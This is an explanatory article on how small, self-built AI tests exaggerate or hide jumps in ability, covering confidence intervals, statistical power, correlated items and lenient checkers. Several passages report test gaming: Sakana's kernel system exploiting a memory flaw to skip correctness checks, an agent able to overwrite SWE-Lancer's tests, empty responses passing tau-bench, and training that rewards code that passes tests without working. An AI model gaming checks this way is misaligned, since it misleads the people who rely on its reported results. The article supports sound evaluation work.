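# How small, self-built tests produce misleading claims of sudden jumps in AI ability

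## What is a small bespoke evaluation, and what is a step change?

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a set of tasks and applying a rule to decide which ones it has done. Many evaluations are public benchmarks, which anyone can use to compare models. A bespoke evaluation is one that a user or maker of a model builds for their own purpose, such as deciding which model to pay for or checking that a new version works in an existing product. Bespoke evaluations are often small, with a few dozen tasks or fewer. The people who build them sometimes publish the results, and often report that a new model did much better than the last one.

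Suppose a company that sells billing software wants to know whether to switch models. Its engineers pick ten coding jobs from their own records, such as fixing an invoice total that rounds the wrong way, adding a missing currency, and speeding up a report that takes a minute to load. Their current model completes two. When a new model comes out, they give it the same jobs, and it completes seven. One of the engineers posts online that AI coding ability has more than tripled.

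Each of the ten jobs is an *item*. The *checker* is whatever determines whether an answer counts as correct. Here it is a set of software tests, which run the altered code and compare its output with the expected output, but it could also have been an engineer reading the code or another AI model. The *attempt budget* is the number of tries and the amount of computing a model gets on each item. The engineers allowed one try. The chance of solving an item in one try is called pass@1, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. A model's output varies between runs, so the same model might complete seven jobs in one run and six in the next.

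The *harness* is the software around the model during the test, which sets its instructions, tools, time limit and limit on tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). A model that can run the company's code and read the error messages will fix more bugs than the same model without those abilities. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats a score as belonging to the model and harness together. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model seemed to have improved at a task involving database queries. The model habitually added a clause that caps the number of rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

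The last component is the *baseline*, the result the engineers compare the new model's score against. Here it is the old model's score of two. The comparison is fair if both models had the same items, harness, attempt budget and checker. If the engineers took the old score from last year's notes, when their tools were worse, then some of the gap between two and seven is due to better tools.

### Why people build their own tests

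One reason is that public benchmarks become saturated, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one model from the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, noted the near-perfect scores on launch day and then described trying the model on every practical task its writers could think of.

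Public benchmarks also end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects, each with the fix a human programmer wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and called for more privately written tests.

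*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly choose training data that resembles benchmark tasks. Newer models may do better on public benchmarks partly for that reason, even if no item leaks. Some public benchmarks are also bad tests. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026. It passed one, judged three to be flawed and could not find enough information to grade the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

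The best reason for a private test may be that it can match the work its owner needs done. Epoch built one from 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded models by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work still needed to be revised or rejected. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. Two of them topped Epoch's own ranking from public benchmarks, which could not have shown that they would fall short.

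Individual users and large laboratories both build small tests of their own. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described collecting tasks just beyond the ability of current models to try on later ones. By then, newer models had solved most of the tasks he had collected. Anthropic wrote tests for its programming tool Claude Code, at first for narrow matters such as concise answers and later for habits such as over-engineering.

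Building such a test has also become easy. In July 2026 Willison released smevals, a tool for small home-made tests, and advised users to let a coding agent read the manual and build the test. Anthropic calls 20 to 50 tasks, taken from real failures, "a great start". It argues that early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a small sample can detect, and that mature products may need larger and harder tests. This is reasonable advice for a team deciding what to fix next, but it gives much less support to an announcement about the progress of AI, because the announcement makes a different kind of claim.

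### Three claims behind one score

The engineer with the billing software could mean any of three things by "seven out of ten".

The most modest claim is an existence claim, that the model can do a certain thing at least once. A single genuine success is enough to establish it. The clearest examples come from mathematics. If a model writes a proof in a formal language and a proof-checking program accepts every step, then the model can prove that theorem. But we can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed before it, how the model would do on similar theorems, or whether last year's model could have found it too.

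Striking demonstrations also count as small bespoke evaluations. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made a short video from one prompt, with no further guidance, and he judged the result about as good as a human expert's. This is decent evidence that the model can make such a video, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

A rate claim says how often a model succeeds on some class of tasks, with a given harness and attempt budget. To support it, a tester has to count failures as well as successes, use enough items, and choose items that resemble the rest of the class. For example, Hong and colleagues report that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. One good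 chart would have been a poor basis for that decision. The billing company's result of seven out of ten suggests a rate of about 70% on similar jobs, with a wide margin of error.

The engineer's post also claimed a *step change*, which is an improvement clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend for that date. To establish one, a tester needs a reliable rate for the new model, comparable rates for several earlier models, and all of their release dates. The company has results for only two models, which is too few to establish a trend.

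Whether seven is a step change depends on how the untested models would have done, but the engineer would have written the same post regardless. If the old model is eighteen months old, and two models released between it and the new one would have completed four and five jobs, then seven is roughly in line with the trend. If the old model is only three months old, and the three before it completed one, one and two, then seven looks like a real break.

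Even a full series of scores can mislead, because a test has a floor and a ceiling. One way to see this is to measure ability by the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. The old model's odds are 2 to 8, or 0.25. The new model's are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, which is 9.3 times higher. Now imagine that each generation of models multiplies the odds by the same 9.3:

| Generation | Odds of success | Expected score out of ten |
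|---|---|---|
| Before the old model | 0.027 | 0.3 |
| Old model | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| New model | 2.33 | 7.0 |
| After the new model | 21.8 | 9.6 |

Progress is perfectly steady on the odds scale, but the scores alone show a leap followed by a slowdown. Real progress may not multiply the odds by a constant. Still, a test whose items are all about equally hard will tend to produce this shape whenever ability rises steadily through its range.

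A capability index reduces the problem by giving each model a single score, estimated statistically from results on many benchmarks, so a model that has reached the ceiling of one benchmark still has room on others. Epoch publishes such an index, and its staff used it for a jump claim in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautioned that the score was "just one data point". The same newsletter put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, so considerable doubt can remain about which of two models is better even when each score draws on many benchmarks.

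Other people use "step change" more loosely. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, who called the model's result a step change and said it beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. He may well be right, but showing a departure from the trend also requires comparing that 96% with what the trend predicted.

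Four of a test builder's choices can create the appearance of a jump. The first is the number of items, since each lucky success on a ten-item test adds ten percentage points. The second is the checker, since a model can gain without getting better at the job if the checker accepts broken code. The third is the attempt budget. For example, the new model might get five tries where the old one had one. The fourth is which items to include or which results to report. Willison wishes that developers would publish prompts on which their previous model failed and the new one succeeds. Such prompts would usefully show that some improvement exists, but a test made only of them would score the old model at 0% and the new one at 100%, however small the real difference between them.

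### How a poor test can hide a jump

Mistakes in the same places can also hide an improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to Anthropic, a researcher at the company then found that the checker had marked 96.12 as wrong because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After the researcher fixed the test and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the grading and the harness changed together, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. Still, the 53-point gap between two scores for the same model is larger than most announced jumps.

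SWE-bench Verified had a similar fault on top of its leaks. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the checker required a function with a particular name that the problem statement never mentioned, so many correct fixes failed. Even a very capable model could hardly pass these 82 problems without inside knowledge. They make up 16% of the benchmark, so the practical limit for a model without that knowledge is around 84%. The best scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, probably in part because of this limit.

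Items that are too easy or too short have the same effect. According to Anthropic, the code-review start-up Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's tests used short one-shot coding problems, while the model's gains were in longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new test with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as models improve.

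Willison ran into this by accident. He spent a weekend programming with a preview of Opus 4.5, and when the preview expired with work still to do, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. He inferred that the work he had given the two models couldn't show a difference between them, not that they were equally good.

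## How much can a test of ten or thirty items show?

The billing company wants to know how often each model would complete jobs like these, but it tested only the ten jobs its engineers happened to pick. Another ten from the same records might have given scores of three and five. A *confidence interval* shows this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the true success rate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of cases over many repeated tests.

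For the old model's two out of ten, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A model at the lower end would complete two or more jobs in only one test in 40, and a model at the upper end would complete two or fewer just as rarely. The interval for the new model's seven out of ten runs from 35% to 93%, so a true rate of 45% would fit either score.

Two intervals can overlap even when the models really differ, so the comparison needs its own calculation. Given nine successes in 20 attempts, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as two and seven, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. The answer, called the p-value, is 7%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. If the new model had completed one more job, the p-value would have been about 2%, and the result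 would have counted as significant.

The new model is probably better, and a p-value of 7% doesn't mean that the two are equally good. The weak part of the engineer's post is the claim "more than tripled". True rates of 30% and 55%, less than a doubling, could produce these scores without much luck, and so could rates of 10% and 80%, an eightfold increase.

### The standard error, and what a score of zero means

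The standard error is the typical distance between a test score and the true rate. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of items beside every score. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten items, 9 with thirty and 3 with three hundred. It shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Each item in a thirty-item test is worth 3.3 points, so three lucky successes raise a model's score by ten points.

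Many reported jumps start from zero, meaning that no earlier model could do the task and the new one can. If a model fails all *n* items, its highest plausible true success rate is the rate *p* at which it would fail them all 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 10% after thirty failures and 26% after ten, a little below the rule's 30%. An old model that succeeds one time in five will score zero on 11% of ten-item tests.

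*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% or more, with a 5% chance of error, takes 299 attempts without a harmful result. Showing that an old model succeeds less than 1% of the time would likewise take 299 attempts without a success.

### Why the usual approximation fails on small tests

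The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve, but ten results are too few to rely on that approximation. For the old model, the method gives an interval from −5% to 45%, even though a success rate can't be negative. For a model that fails every item, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though ten failures don't prove that the model would always fail.

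Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests at each rate for sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time on 100-item tests, and less often on smaller ones. This is partly because a test with every item wrong or every item right produces an interval with no width, which is certain to miss the true rate. When all true rates are equally likely, so are all eleven possible scores on a ten-item test. Two of those eleven scores, zero and ten, produce such intervals, so at most 82% of the intervals can contain the true rate.

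Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics exam. Bootstrapping, which estimates error by resampling the observed results, also gave poor intervals. For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses a corrected formula for proportions. The Bayesian method first treats every true success rate as equally likely. After *S* successes on *N* items, the true rate has a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For seven successes on ten items, the distribution is Beta(8, 4) and the interval runs from 39% to 89%.

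| 95% interval | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −5% to 45% | 42% to 98% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 3% to 56% | 35% to 93% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 6% to 51% | 40% to 89% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0% to 28% | 6% to 52% | 39% to 89% |

The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is usually a little wider than necessary. Its upper limit for zero out of ten is above the 26% given earlier because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Avoiding the method in the first row matters much more than choosing among those in the last three.

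The approximation is even more misleading when it is used to compare two models. It gives a gap of 50 points, plus or minus 38, between the billing company's models, with a p-value below 1%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 7% for the same data. The Bayesian calculation gives a 98.5% probability that the new model is better, with a gap between 4 and 73 points. Fisher's test and the Bayesian calculation disagree less than these figures suggest, because Fisher's test is conservative by design, particularly on small samples. Ten jobs are good evidence that the new model is better, but they show very little about how much better it is.

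Miller recommends the normal formula. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of items, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They point out that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Fisher's test doesn't account for the fact that both models attempted the same ten jobs, but a paired comparison does. Some jobs are hard for every model, and comparing the models job by job removes much of the variation this causes. In an example from Miller, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated gap by a third without adding any items.

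McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for comparing language systems on accuracy. It counts only the items on which the models disagree, since an item that both pass or both fail is no evidence of which is better. The result is most favourable to the engineer if the new model completed both of the old model's jobs and five more, which makes five disagreements, all in the new model's favour. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result as often as five coin tosses all land the same way, which is 6.25% of the time (the p-value). If the new model failed one of the jobs that the old one completed, the disagreements would be six to one and the p-value 12.5%.

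So pairing doesn't make this result significant. The exact version of the test requires at least six disagreements for significance, however many items there are. An approximate version would give the favourable case a p-value of 2.5%, but it is another formula meant for larger samples.

Pairing helps more when testers also repeat their measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared versions of a model after different kinds of additional training, using 30 questions per trait, with each question asked in six wordings. The smallest shift the method could reliably detect was about 3 points when a model's starting score was close to the maximum, and between 6 and 11 points when its results were noisier. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies, which repetition reduces. A test builder whose items vary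 widely in difficulty shouldn't expect 30 of them to detect shifts this small.

### Why 250 runs are not 250 items

Suppose the billing company runs each of its ten jobs 25 times, for a total of 250 runs. If it treats the runs as independent, it will calculate a standard error of 3.2 points for a score near 50%. The true standard error could easily be three times as large, because all 25 runs of a job share that job's difficulty.

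Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of runs per item and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between items. If each item always gives the same result, ρ is 1. If runs of one item are no more alike than runs of different items, it is 0. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

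*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If the jobs' difficulties are evenly spread from impossible to certain, ρ is one third. The design effect is then 1 + 24/3 = 9, so the 250 runs give about as much information as 28 jobs run once each. More runs of these ten jobs could never raise that figure above 30. Miller finds the same limit in terms of variance. On evenly spread items, two attempts at each item cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

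Further runs do measure more precisely how often the model completes these ten jobs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, treats accuracy on a fixed set of items and accuracy on the wider class of such items as separate quantities. An announcement about AI coding ability concerns the wider class. The Firefox test behind the jump in cyber ability reported for Claude Mythos Preview also had far fewer independent items than runs.

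Near-duplicate items cause the same trouble as repeated runs. Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu scored a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. By the formula above, with ρ at about 0.74, 100 problems from ten templates amount to 13 independent ones.

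How much information a test loses by using related items depends on how closely they are related. Qiu also looked at coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project have much less in common than variants of one template. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. However, the error of a test with so few sources can't be estimated reliably from the test alone. Qiu's intervals, calculated by resampling whole projects, contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Earlier results from other systems on the same benchmark gave much better estimates of the error.

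### Small tests checked against larger ones

The arithmetic so far predicts that small tests will often rank models wrongly. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta tested this in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), using stored results for hundreds of models on four large benchmarks. They cut each benchmark down to as few as ten items and checked whether the small version ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full one. They called a small version reliable for a given gap between models if it got the order right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

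Ten random items from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU could reliably rank two models only if their scores were at least 20 points apart. More selective methods of choosing the ten items did better, but none could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, or 3.5 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Those methods use earlier results from up to 300 other models to identify informative items. Someone writing ten new items has no such results, so the 20-point figure is the better guide. With around 250 items, random selection did about as well as the special methods and could separate models roughly 2 points apart.

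Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied a different source of error, the variation between runs of one model on one test. They ran nine small open models 20 times each on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics exam, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The paper reports a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure looks like a mistake, because chance can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points with 30 independent answers, and the largest one for AIME 2024 in the paper's main results is 8.9. But even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model will often differ by two questions.

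Several research groups had reported that further training improved a small DeepSeek model. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models, averaging ten runs on AIME 2024. The original model scored 28.7%. Three models called Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these improvements was significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and also improved on other tests, so at least one of the reported gains was real.

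The researchers recommend at least ten runs for an exam this small. Repeated runs give a steadier score on these 30 questions, but only new questions can show whether an improvement extends beyond them. Two of the retested models made modest gains on the 2024 exam that did not carry over significantly to the 2025 one.

Other sources of error don't shrink when a tester adds items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined tests in which one AI model grades another. Changing the grader or the wording of an instruction would change the scores, but the usual standard error leaves out this variation. Kaplan cites Messing as finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. The current version of the paper gives 53 to 70% for tests of safety and political ideology, so the corrected errors are between two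 and just over three times the usual ones.

These figures don't apply to every test. In the safety test, the choice of grader and its interactions accounted for about 73% of the variance. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a grader, differences between items accounted for about 80%, and adding items would reduce that variance.

Some published intervals are even narrower than the usual ones because they reflect only the variation between reruns of the same items. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

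### Why a significant result from a small test exaggerates

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will give a significant result when there is a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the billing company's models had true success rates of exactly 20% and 70%, a ten-job test analysed with Fisher's method would have a power of 43%, so it would miss this 50-point difference more than half the time.

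Card and colleagues found that low statistical power was common in language research well before the current models. On one benchmark they examined, which had 147 items, a new system would have needed to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The papers claiming improvements on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

Low power makes real improvements easy to miss and inflates the ones that testers find. Suppose the old model's true rate is 20% and the new one's is 40%. On a ten-item test, the smallest gap that is significant by Fisher's method is five items, or 50 points. Any significant result in the right direction must therefore be at least two and a half times the true 20-point difference. About 6% of tests produce such a result, and the average gap among them is 58 points.

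Reporting only the results that reach significance tends to exaggerate effects, even when no one is being dishonest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Picking the best of several results adds further bias. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a 2026 guide for readers of medical research, cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power. The significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them were in the wrong direction.

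The guide also describes how researchers often use the inflated effect to decide how large the next study should be, make it far too small, and then conclude that the first result failed to replicate. The same could happen in tests of models. A team that finds a 58-point jump and repeats the test on fresh items will probably see a jump closer to 20 points, and may mistake this more accurate estimate for a decline in the model's ability.

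### How large a difference must be for a small test to find it

The best argument for small tests is that some differences are very large. You don't need 250 items to tell a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. Yauney and colleagues agree that ten well-chosen items can be enough for a general sense of how good a model is. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks rests on a similar argument.

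The table shows the true success rate a new model needs for an 80% chance of a significant result on tests of different sizes. It assumes that each model attempts every item once and that the tester uses Fisher's exact test.

| Old model's true rate | New model's rate needed, 10 items | New model's rate needed, 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 25% |
| 20% | 88% | 58% |
| 50% | out of reach | 86% |

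If the old model succeeds 20% of the time, the new model's success rate must be 68 percentage points higher for a ten-item test to detect the difference reliably. The required gap falls to 38 points with thirty items and about 10 points with 300. If the old model succeeds half the time, a ten-item test would show a significant improvement only 62% of the time, even if the new model were perfect. A paired analysis can lower these thresholds somewhat, depending on how often the two models succeed on the same items.

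Small tests work best when the old model truly never succeeds. A thirty-item test can then reliably detect a new model that succeeds a quarter of the time. But a tester rarely knows that the old model's success rate is zero, since thirty failures out of thirty are compatible with any rate up to about 10%.

The table also assumes that the items are independent. If a thirty-item test consists of three close variants of each of ten jobs, and the variants are as similar to one another as those in GSM-Symbolic, its effective sample size is about 12, so the ten-item column is the appropriate one to use.

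## What happens when the checker accepts wrong answers?

More items won't help the billing company if its software tests accept code that doesn't work. A checker can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one, and both change the score:

measured rate = true rate × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong answers accepted.

Suppose a model correctly completes 10% of its jobs, and the checker accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. The measured rate is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, and nearly two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose a new model also completes 10% of the jobs, but its mistakes are more convincing. Its code runs without errors and fails only on unusual invoices, so the checker accepts 50% of its wrong answers. The measured rate is now 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%, almost double the first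 model's, even though the new model is no more capable.

If both models truly complete one job in ten, the software tests would have to accept about 11% of the old model's wrong answers and 67% of the new one's to produce the billing company's scores of two and seven. That difference is so large that leniency probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

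A checker that accepts the same share of wrong answers from both models shrinks any real gap between them and can't create a false one. For example, if it accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, true success rates of 20% and 70% would show up as 36% and 76%. But the share may rise from one model to the next, which can create a false gap. Developers train many coding models by rewarding code that passes tests, and this can also reward code that passes without working.

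Claims that an ability has risen from zero are especially unreliable. If a model can't do any of 20 tasks and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, there is a 64% chance that the model will appear to complete at least one.

### A perfect score on the MIT curriculum

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, could solve every question in a test drawn from MIT's courses. The researchers had collected 4,550 questions and solutions from problem sets and exams in 30 mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. Their test was a random selection of 288 of these questions, excluding any that relied on images.

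GPT-4 reached 100% in stages. It first answered from the question alone. The researchers then tried other prompts on the questions it got wrong. They added solved examples of similar questions (few-shot prompting), asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), had the model criticise and redo its own answer, and finally told it to answer as various experts.

| Prompts tried so far | Reported score | Questions left, approximately |
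|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 90% | 29 |
| Plus solved examples | 93% | 20 |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 14 |
| Plus self-criticism | 97% | 9 |
| Plus expert roles | 100% | 0 |

GPT-4 also graded the answers, comparing each one with the official solution and giving it a mark out of five. A question that received full marks counted as solved, and only the others went on to the next prompt, so the score could rise but never fall. The procedure used the solutions to decide when to stop retrying, which a student in an exam couldn't do. Each retry also created another chance for GPT-4 to give a wrong answer full marks.

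The paper spread quickly online. Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, found it the day after its release and concluded within two hours that the dataset was suspect. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* reports that they found ten unsolvable questions. A sound grader would have failed GPT-4 on any unsolvable question in the test, so a perfect score should have raised suspicion.

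The students also found that the prompts included solved examples from the questions most similar to the one GPT-4 had to answer, and some were so similar that they gave away the solution. They compared the model to someone "fed the answers to a test right before taking it".

GPT-4 supposedly scored 90% from the questions alone, so the leaked examples can't explain that score. The students reran that stage and had people, including volunteers with PhD-level expertise, grade the answers. Of the first 96 questions graded, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Analytics India Magazine reported a figure of 62.5% for the rerun.

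The formula gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-4, as the grader, accepted wrong answers. If it accepted every right answer, a true rate of 58% and a measured rate of 90% imply that it accepted about 76% of the wrong ones. This falls to about 69% if the invalid and mostly correct answers are counted as right. Neither figure is precise, because the rerun produced new answers, the students' grading was preliminary, and a sample of 96 has a margin of error of about 10 points.

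On 24 June, three of the paper's MIT co-authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement about it. Another co-author, Iddo Drori of Boston University, withdrew the paper the same day. The comment in the withdrawal record is that the authors "did not receive permission to release the data", and the record doesn't mention the grading. Solar-Lezama also said that MIT's instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, according to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), which summarises a report in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*.

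GPT-4 may still have been a big improvement over its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The paper reported that GPT-3.5 solved about a third of the curriculum. If the same lenient grader produced that figure, GPT-3.5's true rate was probably lower, and well below the 58% that the students found for GPT-4.

### Record speeds from code that did nothing

A checker that runs code and compares numbers can also fail. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. On 186 tasks, its kernels were at least as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and some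 operations reportedly ran at least 50 times faster.

The checker compared each kernel's output with the output of the PyTorch version. Outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups, and within days Sakana acknowledged a fault. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check altogether.

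*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a checker can accept a kernel that does nothing. The checker reads the kernel's output from memory that may still hold the correct answer from an earlier calculation. The kernel leaves that answer in place, so it passes, and it is also extremely fast.

Sakana's method made such failures more likely to matter. It generated many kernels, timed them, and showed the fastest accepted ones to the language models as examples for the next round. Even if very few kernels exploit a flaw in the checker, they will probably be among the fastest, so the search will keep them and produce more like them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that in a different system, once one attempt had found an exploit, later attempts tended to inherit it.

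Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later put the likely improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a digest of a Nikkei Asia report. That is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times, which would still be useful.

The company's researchers examined the problem in a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. A single fake speed-up of 50 times adds about 0.25 to an average over 200 tasks but barely moves the median.

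### Passing without doing the task

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to look for similar faults in ten widely used tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In seven tests, the checker could be wrong about whether an agent had completed a task. Seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as a shortcut that let an agent succeed without the intended skill.

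One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. However, the checker only tests whether the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

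The GPT-4o agent could still have been much more useful, because it may have completed many of the possible tasks while wrongly changing bookings in some of the impossible ones. A new model could gain points on a test like this by being more passive.

Zhu and colleagues found that on SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the benchmark's tests with one that always succeeds and score 100% without doing any of the work. They also re-examined the kernels from Sakana's February release and found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. The benchmark had varied the numbers it fed to each kernel, but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so kernels that worked for only one shape or layout passed.

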